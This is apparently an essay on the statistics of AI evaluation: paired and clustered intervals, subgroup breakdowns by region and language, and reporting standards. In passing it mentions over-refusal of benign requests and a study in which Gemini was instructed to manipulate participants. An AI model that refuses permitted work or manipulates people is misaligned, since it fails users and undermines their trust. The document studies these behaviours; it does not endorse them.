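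A directional claim based on expert review still needs evidence. "Less likely" and "more likely" describe frequency, but Anthropic gives no counts for them. Experts who know which model they are reading may also find the changes they expect, and hiding the model's name would prevent that.

Anthropic also answers that users have more protection than the bare model provides. On claude.ai, with the system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 94% (± 7%) of the self-harm conversations, compared with 60% (± 14%) through the API. The difference of 34 ± 16 points is clear even with about 50 conversations in each setting. But it doesn't show how Fable 5.1 compares with its predecessor, Fable 5, which scored 100% on claude.ai. Fable 5.1 probably failed three conversations there and Fable 5 none, a difference that could easily be chance.

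Critics also interpret changes without confidence intervals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* treats a drop from 99.8% to 96.3% on an OpenAI test, apparently one of prompt injection, as a regression. That reading is plausible, since the drop would be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison with about 120 or more independent attacks, but the post doesn't establish the sample size. Mowshowitz also considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test. OpenAI had given the reason itself when it said that its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 came from the same data as the model's training, so they couldn't show how it would handle new attacks.

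*Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the refusal rate on benign requests "importantly worse" because it rose to 0.23%, from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise would be statistically significant with about 3,300 independent prompts per model, which is not a large number for this kind of test. Its importance is harder to defend, because it amounts to 18 more refusals in 10,000 requests, all on sensitive subjects, and the review later calls the new rate acceptable.

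### What scores alone cannot settle

Without prompt-level results, outsiders can't run a paired test, which can determine whether a small delta is significant. One example is the five-point fall in child safety between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1. If the correlation between the two models' results is r, the margin on the difference is √(6² + 5² − 2 × r × 6 × 5) points. An r of zero gives the ± 7.8 used above. An r of 0.67, as in the 500-prompt example, gives ± 4.6, which makes the fall significant, as would any r above 0.6.

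Clustering could make the margin of error wider. Anthropic generates several conversations from one scenario in at least some of its multi-turn tests. If the child-safety conversations share scenarios and tend to fail together, even ± 7.8 is too narrow. So "within the margin of error" might be correct or too reassuring, and Anthropic has the data needed to tell which.

Prompt-level results would also let outsiders regrade the responses. They could check whether translation requests explain the whole fall in GPT-5.5's hate score, whether the extremism failures have a similar cause, and how many of Gemini's "non-egregious" losses another reviewer would call serious. Developers have good reasons not to publish dangerous prompts and answers in full, but they could safely publish a table of passes and fails with a code for each prompt and scenario, which would be enough to calculate a paired,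 clustered interval.

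## Breakdowns by region, language and category

Readers of a system card often want to know whether the new model got worse in Hindi, in Latin America or on questions about weapons. A subgroup breakdown splits the overall result to answer such questions, but each subgroup has fewer prompts than the full evaluation, and each additional subgroup is another chance to mistake noise for a real change.

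Suppose an evaluator tests an old and a new model in eight regions, with 100 prompts per model in each, and both models' true rate of appropriate behaviour is 90% in every region. If the two models' results are independent, each regional delta has a standard error of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 4.24 points. The highest of the eight deltas will be on average 2.85 standard errors above the lowest, a gap of 2.85 × 4.24 = 12 points, even though no region has really changed. The chance that at least one region shows a "significant" change at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%.

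Here is one invented set of results of this kind:

| Region | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (points) | −9 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +3 | +6 |

Region A's fall is 9 ÷ 4.24 = 2.1 standard errors, which gives p = 0.03. A summary saying the new model "regressed in region A and improved in region H" would be wrong about both regions, even though it would match the table.

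### A grid of 112 cells

Anthropic's single-turn test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If two models behaved identically and an evaluator tested every combination at the 5% level, an average of 5.6 combinations (112 × 0.05) would show a significant difference by chance, and about half of those would look like declines in performance.

The cells also contain few responses. The published margin for Claude Fable 5.1 on this test corresponds to about 3,600 independent responses, or 32 per cell if they are spread evenly, so one extra failure lowers a cell's score by about 3 points. If a model failed 5% of the time in every area and language, each cell would have a 19% chance (0.95³²) of a perfect score, and about 22 of the 112 cells would score 100%. About eight others would have four or more failures and score 87.5% or less. Readers would take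 these differences for strengths and weaknesses, even though the model's underlying failure rate is the same in every cell.

Translating each prompt into all seven languages makes a chance pattern look even more convincing, because an unlucky choice of prompts in one policy area lowers the score in several languages at once. The average number of false alarms stays at 5.6, but they tend to occur together, so low scores in all seven languages look like seven separate confirmations of a weakness in that area.

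An evaluator can correct for 112 comparisons with the methods described earlier, but with Bonferroni a cell would have to change by about 3.5 standard errors to be significant. It is usually better to run fewer tests. One can check whether the delta varies by policy area, another whether it varies by language, and a third whether particular combinations of the two depart from those patterns. If none of the three gives a significant result, there is little reason to look for the worst cell.

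### Why the smallest groups look the most extreme

Regions rarely have equal numbers of prompts. Suppose one region has 25 per model and another has 400, with both models still at 90%. The standard errors of the deltas are then 8.5 and 2.1 points. The small region will show a fall of 5 points or more by chance 28% of the time, and the large one 0.9% of the time. If regions are ranked by delta, small regions will therefore tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of the list.

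*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) uses kidney cancer in US counties to show that small groups tend to have the most extreme rates. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, the South and the West, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. In a county with a few hundred residents, a single case puts the rate among the highest in the nation, and no cases puts it among the lowest. Wainer makes the same point about small schools, which donors once promoted because so many were among the best performers, although small schools were also over-represented among the worst.

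Maps and rankings can still mislead after statistical adjustment. *All maps of parameter estimates are misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) shows that when analysts pull uncertain estimates towards the average, the extremes come mostly from counties with a lot of data, because the estimates for counties with little data have moved to the middle. Colouring regions red and green by their estimates, adjusted or not, will mislead in one direction or the other, so each estimate should be shown with its interval.

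A language's score can be as imprecise as a small group's, even when the language has as many prompts as the others. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) argues that models' answers to factual questions vary more from one attempt to the next in some languages, and that this variability is a key cause of the gaps between languages. Combining several answers to each question reduced the gaps. One response per prompt may therefore give a less precise score in Swahili than in English. Users usually see only one answer, so the gap affects them whatever its cause.

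### Testing whether the regions differ

In the invented results, region A's fall is significant and region B's fall of 5 points is not (p = 0.24), but this doesn't show that the new model's change differed between the regions. The two falls differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of √2 × 4.24 = 6.0 points (p = 0.5). Gelman and Hal Stern (2006) make this point in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, using the example of two studies with estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second is far from significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is not significant.

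An interaction test checks the right thing, which is whether the delta itself differs between subgroups. For several regions with equal standard errors, the evaluator subtracts the average delta from each regional delta, squares the results, adds them up and divides by the squared standard error. The average in the example is −1, so the sum is

(64 + 16 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 16 + 49) ÷ 18 = 8.6

If all eight regions had the same true delta, this figure would average 7, one less than the number of regions. A value of 8.6 or more would occur 29% of the time. The results give no reason to think the regions differ, even though A and H are 15 points apart.

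Interaction tests need a lot of data. The comparison of region A with the other seven combined has a standard error of √(18 + 18 ÷ 7) = 4.54 points, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.80 × 4.54 = 12.7 points. Reliably finding a 5-point difference would take about 650 prompts per model in every region, since 7.85 × 0.18 × (1 + 1 ÷ 7) ÷ 0.05² = 646. Even with a simple split into two halves, the difference between the halves has twice the standard error of the overall delta, so detecting it takes four times as many prompts as detecting an overall change of the same size.

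Whether one region changed more than another can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose failures rise from 1% to 2% in one region and from 10% to 20% in another. The second change is ten times as large in percentage points, but failures doubled in both regions. Percentage points are the better measure for deciding where harm grew most. The ratio is also worth checking when looking for a fault specific to one region, because a single cause that doubles failures everywhere would produce this pattern.

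### Pulling regional results towards the average

The hierarchical model applied earlier to nine measures also works for regions, and it can estimate from the data how much the true deltas vary. The eight deltas in the example have a variance of 154 ÷ 7 = 22. Sampling variation accounts for 4.24² = 18 of that, which leaves a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points, for real differences between regions.

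Each region then keeps 4 ÷ (4 + 18) = 18% of its distance from the average:

- Region A was 8 points below the average of −1, so its estimate becomes −1 − 0.18 × 8 = −2.5 points.
- Region H was 7 points above, so its estimate becomes −1 + 0.18 × 7 = +0.3 points.

The gap between the best and worst regions shrinks from 15 points to under 3. Region A's raw 95% interval runs from −17.3 to −0.7. The interval around its new estimate runs from about −6.9 to +2.0, and is narrower because the new estimate also uses data from the other regions.

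This interval treats the 2-point spread as known, but eight regions are too few to estimate it precisely. Based on the same sum of squares, true spreads from 0 to about 8.5 points are compatible with the data. With a spread of 8.5, region A would keep 80% of its distance from the average, and its estimate would be −7.4. An evaluator should therefore show how the estimates change under different spreads, particularly for safety measures. With the 2-point spread, a region with 25 prompts would keep only 4 ÷ (4 + 72) = 5% of its distance from the average, so the model would report almost the same change there however much the region's behaviour had actually changed.

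Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, fitted such a model to the scores of seven language models on tests of knowledge and reasoning in 63 languages. A typical language was about 8 or 9 points from the level expected for the model and test. With a spread that large, a score with a standard error of 3 points would keep nearly 90% of its distance from that level. But this spread in performance levels doesn't show how much the change between two releases varies across languages. A model can be consistently worse in Hindi than in English while its successor improves equally in both.

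Uppadhyay and colleagues also found that the seven models ranked languages in much the same order, and concluded that the gaps are not sampling noise. They are probably right for gaps of this size, and the order followed how much text each language has online. However, agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems because every model answered the same questions, so a badly translated test would also lower all seven scores in that language.

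### Star signs and a heart drug

Medical researchers have argued about subgroup results for longer than AI evaluators have, and they have better records of what happened afterwards. The ISIS-2 trial (1988) gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 people with a suspected heart attack. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died of vascular causes, a difference far larger than chance would explain. The investigators also divided the patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results are.

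| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| All others | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |

Aspirin appeared to do slight harm to people born under Gemini or Libra. An interaction test on the table would not have exposed this implausible result. On the log-odds scale that trials commonly use, the effect for these two signs differs from the effect for the other ten by 0.43, with a standard error of 0.13, which gives p = 0.0015. This p-value is misleading because the investigators picked the two signs after seeing the results. Twelve signs make 66 possible pairs, and 66 × 0.0015 = 0.1, so a pair this striking is not very surprising. The investigators advised taking the overall result as the best estimate for every sign, which amounts to shrinking each sign's estimate all the way to the average.

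Differences between regions are harder to dismiss than differences between astrological signs. In the PLATO trial, Wallentin and colleagues (2009) compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients from 43 countries. Over a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes, compared with 11.7% of those on clopidogrel. Among the 1,814 patients in North America, the order reversed, with 11.9% on ticagrelor and 9.6% on clopidogrel. The interaction test for region gave p = 0.045.

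Chance was one explanation. The investigators had examined 33 subgroup divisions without correcting for multiple comparisons, so they could expect one or two significant interactions by chance alone (33 × 0.05 = 1.7), and they found three. Mahaffey and colleagues (2011) calculated that even if ticagrelor worked equally well everywhere, clopidogrel would appear better in at least one of the four regions 32% of the time.

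The other explanation was aspirin, which patients took alongside either drug. In the United States, 54% of patients took a daily dose of 300 mg or more, compared with 2% elsewhere. Of 37 factors that Mahaffey and colleagues examined, only the aspirin dose accounted for much of the regional difference. Ticagrelor also did no better than clopidogrel among patients outside the United States on high doses, although there were too few of them to be sure. But this explanation came from a search through 37 candidates, and doctors chose the dose, so patients on high doses may have differed in other ways.

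European regulators approved ticagrelor in December 2010. That month the FDA asked for more analysis, and in July 2011 it approved the drug with a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, against aspirin doses above 100 mg a day. Neither explanation had been established, but the warning made sense either way, because it would protect patients if aspirin was the cause and do them little harm if the result was due to chance. The FDA also based the warning on the aspirin dose, which a doctor can change, rather than on the country.

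For an AI evaluator, "region" can likewise stand in for something else, such as the language of the prompt, the topics people ask about or the safeguards active in a local product. Different ways of assigning a region can also disagree. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) assigned web pages to countries from their addresses. Even among its most confident labels, only 41% matched the locale the page declared and 22% matched the country of the server. A developer who sorts conversations by internet address has a similar problem, and mislabelled conversations make any real differences between regions harder to detect.

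### Persuasion in three countries

Readers may also be unable to learn what they want to know from a breakdown, even when the differences it shows are far too large to be noise. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. About two-thirds talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards one side of a choice, in some cases with explicitly manipulative tactics. The rest read cards containing arguments for one side. The researchers then recorded whether people's beliefs had strengthened or flipped, and whether people would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

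Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, after correction for multiple testing. Many of the p-values were below one in a billion. Most differences between the UK and the US were not significant (9 of 14 according to the text, but 7 of 12 according to the full table). Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results on AI manipulation from one region may not generalise to another.

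The tests don't quite support that. They pool everyone in a country, including those who only read cards, so they compare how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much the AI contributed. Suppose 40% of people in one country change their minds after reading the cards and 50% after talking to the AI, while in another country the figures are 20% and 30%. The pooled rates differ a great deal, but the AI adds 10 points in both. An interaction test between country and experimental condition would show whether the AI's effect differs by country, and the researchers have the data to run one.

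The materials differed too, with participants in each country considering different policies. The riskier investment fund could gain or lose 30% in a year in India and 25% in the other two countries. The bonus that people could give away was $3, £3 or ₹180, which are not worth the same to the people who receive them. Adapting a study to local conditions makes it more realistic, but also makes it harder to attribute a difference between countries to the people or to the AI.

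The differences didn't all go in the same direction either. In health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to commit themselves to an action but less likely to strengthen their beliefs, so "more easily manipulated" would be a poor summary. On flipped beliefs about public policy, the US differed significantly from both India and the UK, which did not differ significantly from each other. The study gives good reason to test in more than one country, but little basis for using results from two countries to predict how people in a third would respond.

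### Hindi in a test of news chatbots

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web on the day's news for 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected articles from six BBC services and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions per service, which gave 350 questions per service in total. The chatbots answered 79.3% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish services, and all six chatbots scored lowest on Hindi.

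Sampling variation doesn't explain the 9.6-point gap between Hindi and the next-lowest service. Six chatbots answered each question, so the answers form clusters. Even under the most cautious assumption, that six answers to a question count as only one, the standard error of the gap is √(0.793 × 0.207 ÷ 350 + 0.889 × 0.111 ÷ 350) = 2.7 points, so the gap is 3.5 standard errors. It remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 possible pairs of services. The agreement between the chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems, since a difficult batch of Hindi questions would have lowered all six scores.

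Harder questions could also explain the gap between Hindi and the other languages. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. Comparing similar topics narrowed the gap but did not close it. The questions in each language came from different articles, and one model wrote them all, perhaps less well in Hindi. All queries also came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search results towards English pages, so a user in Delhi might get better answers.

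Suzgun and colleagues blame the gap more on web search than on the chatbots' grasp of Hindi. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site, and they often gave a figure from an English article that differed from the one in the Hindi story. With search turned off, they got nearly 60% of the Hindi questions right, about the same as for the US and Canadian service (51% to 61%). If the Hindi questions were harder, the gap would probably have appeared without search too.

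The finding applies to Hindi news searches rather than to non-English languages in general, since accuracy in the other four languages was within 2.4 points of English. It also measures accuracy at only one point in time. To show that a new model had become worse in Hindi, an evaluator would need to run both the old and new models on the same Hindi questions and test whether the change in accuracy differs from the changes in the other languages.

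### Prompts, translations and graders

Evaluators who compare languages must either write prompts separately in each language, which keeps the prompts natural but changes their content, or translate one set, which keeps the content but may introduce distortions.

Separate prompts are the larger problem in *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026), which gave 28 models scanned civil-service exams from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. A single model's scores differed by as much as 67.9 points between two regions. Kim and colleagues attribute the variation to nation and script, but each region set its own exam. The EU questions were official samples, while most of the others came from past papers. The design therefore can't show whether a model scored low on the Japanese exam because it reads Japanese badly or because that exam is harder. *The Multilingual Artificial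 Hivemind* (2026) also used prompts written separately in each language, and acknowledges that part of its variation may come from topics. It ranked languages by five measures, and only Basque kept the same position under all of them.

Testing people on the same questions can help show whether one region's questions are harder than another's. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,607 questions about local expressions in five Chinese-speaking regions. Eleven models averaged 60.9% on the questions from Taiwan, 54.2% on those from Malaysia and 31.5% on those from Singapore. Human scores ranged only from 78.1% to 85.6%, and people did slightly better on Singapore's questions than on Malaysia's. Singapore's questions were therefore not unusually hard for people, though the questions may still have differed in ways that matter only to models.

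The grader's error rate can also differ between languages. A grader that gets 2% of verdicts wrong in English turns a true score of 99% into about 97%, as shown earlier. If it gets 10% wrong in Swahili, the same true score becomes 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 89%. Grader error accounts for the entire 8-point gap. If the prompts and the grader stay the same, most of this error cancels when two models are compared in the same language, so a change in behaviour between releases is easier to establish for each language than a gap between languages.

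### Measuring a noise floor first

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how much scores vary within a single language before testing whether they differ between languages. The study tested ten open models on 362 short items about social stereotypes and on machine translations of those items into seven other languages. For each item, a score above 0.5 means that the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped wording than to the opposite one.

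To find the noise floor, Kumar reworded the English items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had a language model rewrite 100 of them. The average score typically moved by 0.008. English items scored 0.536, and translated ones scored lower for every model in every language, but the sizes differed:

| Language | Drop below English |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.007 |
| French | 0.017 |
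| Chinese | 0.019 |
| Arabic | 0.020 |
| Korean | 0.026 |
| Swahili | 0.029 |
| Hindi | 0.030 |

The drop in Spanish scores is no bigger than the drop from rewording the English. All ten models scored lower in Spanish, but they all read the same translations, so their results are not independent evidence. Kumar therefore averaged each item's results across the models and compared items. In that comparison, scores fell clearly further in Hindi, Swahili and Korean than in reworded English, while French, Chinese and Arabic were borderline.

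Kumar also added artificial shifts of known size to check whether the procedure would detect them. It detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in 19%. Most of the real drops were of a size the test often misses, so the ones that reached significance probably overstate the true change. Detecting a shift of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items per language.

Even the clear drops don't show that the models are less biased in Hindi. If a model kept the same preferences in a weaker form, the items with the highest stereotype scores in English should still rank highest in translation. The correlation between an item's English and translated scores was only 0.23, compared with 0.48 between the English original and its rewording. Individual scores stayed as far from neutral as in English but pointed in different directions, so more of them cancelled out in the average. Poor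 translation explains some of the drop, but the faithful translations alone showed nearly as large a drop.

Other researchers have used simpler noise floors. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) generated the same debates more than once and found that the gap between Chinese and English exceeded the variation between repeats on two of its three measures of similarity. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) repeated its test three times on 40 articles, and the results varied by less than the width of its confidence interval. Repeats capture only randomness in the responses. Rewording the prompts is a stricter check because it also captures sensitivity to phrasing, which translation inevitably changes.

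### When the average hides harm

So far the danger has been seeing differences that aren't there. The opposite mistake is to look only at the overall delta, which can be near zero while some users are much worse off. The results of Zheng and colleagues contain an example. Two of their models, Ministral-3-14B and SEA-LION-27B, averaged 48.8% and 49.8% across the five regions. By region, the difference between them looks like this:

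| Region | Ministral | SEA-LION | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 54.6% | 67.7% | +13.1 |
| Malaysia | 54.3% | 61.5% | +7.2 |
| Taiwan | 67.3% | 74.2% | +6.9 |
| Singapore | 32.4% | 36.9% | +4.5 |
| Hong Kong | 35.6% | 8.5% | −27.1 |

A company that switched from Ministral to SEA-LION because of the averages would expect a slight gain, but its Hong Kong customers would get a model that hardly ever chose the right meaning of a local expression. The unpaired margin of error on the Hong Kong difference, calculated from the published standard errors, is 1.96 × √(2.1² + 1.2²) = 4.7 points, so the difference would remain significant after any correction for comparing five regions. The cause may be that the Hong Kong questions are largely in written Cantonese. Two releases from one developer would probably differ less than these models, which come from different developers,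 but they could show the same pattern.

Changes that affect small groups are even easier to miss. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 prompts are in a particular dialect, and failures among them rise from one (5%) to five (25%). This moves the overall score by 0.4 points. Neither the overall score nor a breakdown with 20 dialect prompts would be likely to reveal the change. About 50 dialect prompts per model would usually be enough to detect so large a rise (7.85 × 0.235 ÷ 0.2² = 46). To plan for collecting them, the evaluator has to ask in advance who could be seriously harmed.

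The overall score can also move in the opposite direction to every subgroup's score. For example, an old model might score 95% in English and 75% in Hindi on a test that is 90% English and 10% Hindi, for an overall 93%. Its successor improves to 96% and 77%, but the test is now 60% English, so the overall score drops to 88%. Running both models on the same prompts prevents this.

An evaluator who finds a worrying fall in one region can retest that region on new prompts, as with any other flagged measure. In the eight-region example, the evaluator could write 400 new prompts for region A and run both models on them. The retest would show a significant fall about 95% of the time if the true fall is 9 points, but only about 7% of the time if it is 1 point.

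## Reporting standards and what a write-up should state

Most guidance on how to report AI evaluation results dates from 2025 and 2026. It calls for developers to report the uncertainty in their scores, but none of it sets a rule for when they may say that a behaviour went up or down.

### What the AI standards ask for

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for how the reports that accompany new models describe tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. At a minimum, a developer must give a standard error, confidence interval or similar measure with each result, and state the confidence level of any interval. For full credit, the developer must also say how many times it ran the test. STREAM is voluntary and assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet the criterion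 on uncertainty and still call a 7-point fall "on par".

STREAM's own sample text shows how even a labelled interval can mislead. An imaginary model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, a margin of 5.2 points. Elsewhere, the sample gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, variation between runs alone would produce a margin of 1.96 × 8.2 ÷ √10 = 5.1 points. The printed interval therefore seems to leave out the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

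*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

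Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts ten times, and we compare their average scores on each prompt. Randomness in the responses gives the difference a variance of 0.01, and the true difference varies between prompts with a variance of 0.03. For these exact prompts, the standard error of the mean difference is √(0.01 ÷ 100) = 0.01, or 1 point. For similar prompts in general, the two variances add, so the standard error is √(0.04 ÷ 100) = 0.02, or 2 points. A 3-point fall is therefore clear evidence of a decline on these prompts (3 standard errors), but not on similar prompts in general (1.5 standard errors).

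NIST asks evaluators to state the quantity they are estimating and their assumptions. It favours mixed models, which gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy in its analysis of 22 language models but depend on more assumptions. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a separate draft for comment, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. Both documents are voluntary.

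In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, completed its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance asks outside evaluators to report uncertainty, run each item several times, use power analysis where possible to decide how many items they need, and apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model they compare. But it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, tests of refusals, and the interpretation of results, so it gives no direct help with small differences in behaviour.

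Some of the guidance could make small differences harder to detect. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of a test's items to tune prompts and settings, and keeping 20–30% for the final result. With 500 prompts, that leaves 100 to 150 for the comparison, which roughly doubles the margin of error relative to using all 500. The guidance adds that large tests don't need to set aside so much for tuning.

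The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding rule. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. The Network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. A developer that ignores sampling variation would struggle to demonstrate any of these, but the requirements don't specify how large a fall it may call "on par".

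The UK AI Security Institute contributes to comparing models mainly through software. It funds inspect_evals, whose maintainers, Abbas and colleagues, call single runs and comparisons based only on averages "methodologically unsound". They also check each new version of a published test against the original and accept results within 5% of it, a tolerance wider than many behavioural differences.

### What clinical trials and opinion polls require

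CONSORT, the checklist many medical journals require authors to follow when reporting randomised trials, calls for the estimated difference between treatments and its precision, such as a 95% interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, it recommends giving both absolute and relative differences. Researchers must also distinguish the subgroup analyses they planned from those they added later. STREAM calls for uncertainty on each model's score but not on the difference between two models.

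ICH E17, which drug regulators agreed internationally in 2017, is a guideline for trials that run in several regions. It recommends that companies plan in advance how to divide patients between regions and how to check whether the drug's effect is consistent across them. It is formally guidance, but a company that ignores it risks having a regulator question its results. AI developers could adopt the same practice by deciding before testing which languages or regions to compare, and collecting enough prompts for each.

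The American Association for Public Opinion Research requires its members to disclose the wording of their questions, the sample size and, for random samples, the sampling error. They must also say whether the margin of error accounts for clustering and weighting. If system cards followed a similar rule, readers would know whether the margins in Anthropic's multilingual tests account for clustering among translations of the same prompt.

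None of these older rules sets a general threshold for calling a result an increase or a decrease. Drug researchers set the criterion in each trial's protocol. AI developers could write a similar protocol for each release. This is called preregistration, and the Network already describes it as best practice.

Some AI researchers already separate their main tests from exploratory ones. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) lists the tests it corrected with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and labels its separate analyses of individual benchmarks exploratory, so readers can see which p-values are corrected. But such a list guards against selective reporting only if researchers write it before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could avoid correcting a result by calling it exploratory.

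### How often developers report uncertainty

A report can include confidence intervals and still leave out most of what a reader needs. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Google's report was otherwise the least detailed. Even counting criteria met only partially, it met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, compared with 11 of 20 for OpenAI's and 11 of 23 for Anthropic's.

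None of the three reports specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusions. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard when a company weighs many kinds of evidence, and suggest publishing an indicative set of results instead of a binding threshold. It is much easier for a single behaviour measure, because the developer needs to specify only an equivalence margin.

Three reports are too few to describe the industry, and practice has since changed, as the many margins of error in Anthropic's September 2026 card show. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test. But those are research papers, and Arawjo doesn't date them, so the figure is poor evidence about today's system cards. There is no comparable count of how often system cards published in 2026 give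 an interval for a difference in behaviour.

### Standard errors or 95% intervals on a chart

An error bar that extends one standard error on either side of a score contains the true value about 68% of the time. A 95% interval is about twice as wide. Arawjo argues that readers treat either kind of bar as nearly certain to contain the true value, so the shorter bars make them overconfident.

The type of error bar matters most when readers check whether two bars overlap. Suppose two independent scores have equal standard errors and their bars just touch. If the bars show one standard error, the gap between the scores is 2 ÷ √2 = 1.41 standard errors of the difference, which gives p = 0.16. If they show 95% intervals, the gap is 3.92 ÷ √2 = 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which gives p = 0.006. The two charts would look the same, so each needs a label identifying the type of bar.

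Developers often don't say what their error bars show. Arawjo found that Scale AI labelled its bars only as a "range". Anthropic described some of its bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. The phrase suggests that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem but kept the set of problems fixed, so the bars would not include variation from the choice of problems. By contrast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, labelled its bars as 95% intervals.

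Standard errors are still useful in a table because readers can combine two of them to get the standard error of a difference, or calculate an interval at any confidence level. Arawjo also wants developers to report them, but not as error bars. This is sensible except for small samples and scores near 0% or 100%, which need a Wilson interval or similar.

Bars showing 95% intervals can also mislead readers. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which readers treated the end of an error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. Readers made better judgements from charts whose shading faded gradually beyond the interval, and Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that fades out at 99.9%.

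The main problem with both designs is that separate bars for the two models can't show the benefit of pairing. Plotting the difference itself is better. In the 500-prompt example, the chart would have a dot at −2 and a line from −4.1 to +0.1, with marks at zero and at the 3-point margin on either side. Readers could see that the line crosses both zero and the −3 mark, so the result is undetermined.

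### A poor paragraph and a better one

Suppose the 500-prompt example is a test of honesty, with half the prompts in English and half in Spanish. A developer might write:

> The new model is about as honest as its predecessor (89% vs 91%). The small drop is within the margin of error and comes mainly from Spanish.

Here is a version that gives readers what they need:

> The new model answered honestly on 89% of prompts and the old model on 91%, a difference of −2.0 points (95% interval: −4.1 to +0.1). Both models answered the same 500 prompts once each, and we calculated the interval from the prompt-by-prompt differences. We wrote every prompt separately, so none is a translation or rewording of another. Before testing, we chose 3 points as the largest difference that would not matter. The interval includes zero and extends beyond −3, so this test does not settle whether honesty declined.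 Honesty is one of nine measures we compared for this release, and the table shows them all. We have changed the grader since the last release, so we reran the old model and graded both models with the new grader. We planned one breakdown, by language. The score fell 1.6 points in English and 2.4 in Spanish, but the gap between those falls (0.8 ± 4.3 points) is too uncertain to show that the languages differ. We will retest both models on 1,200 new prompts, enough to detect a 2-point fall about 80% of the time.

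The margin for the language comparison is 1.96 × 2 × 1.09 = 4.3 points, because a difference between two halves has twice the standard error of the overall delta.

Each item prevents a particular mistake:

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Both scores and the difference | A ratio such as "twice as many failures" hides how rare the failures are |
| An interval for the difference | Readers combine the two models' separate margins and get ± 3.7 points instead of ± 2.1 |
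| Number of prompts and of responses to each | Readers mistake 50 prompts run ten times for 500 different prompts |
| Whether the comparison is paired | Readers can't tell whether a wide interval reflects too few prompts or a wasteful method |
| How the analysis handles clusters | If the 500 prompts were 50 prompts in ten wordings that always agreed, the true margin would be ± 6.8 points |
| The equivalence margin, and when the developer chose it | A developer could choose 5 points after seeing the result and call the models equivalent |
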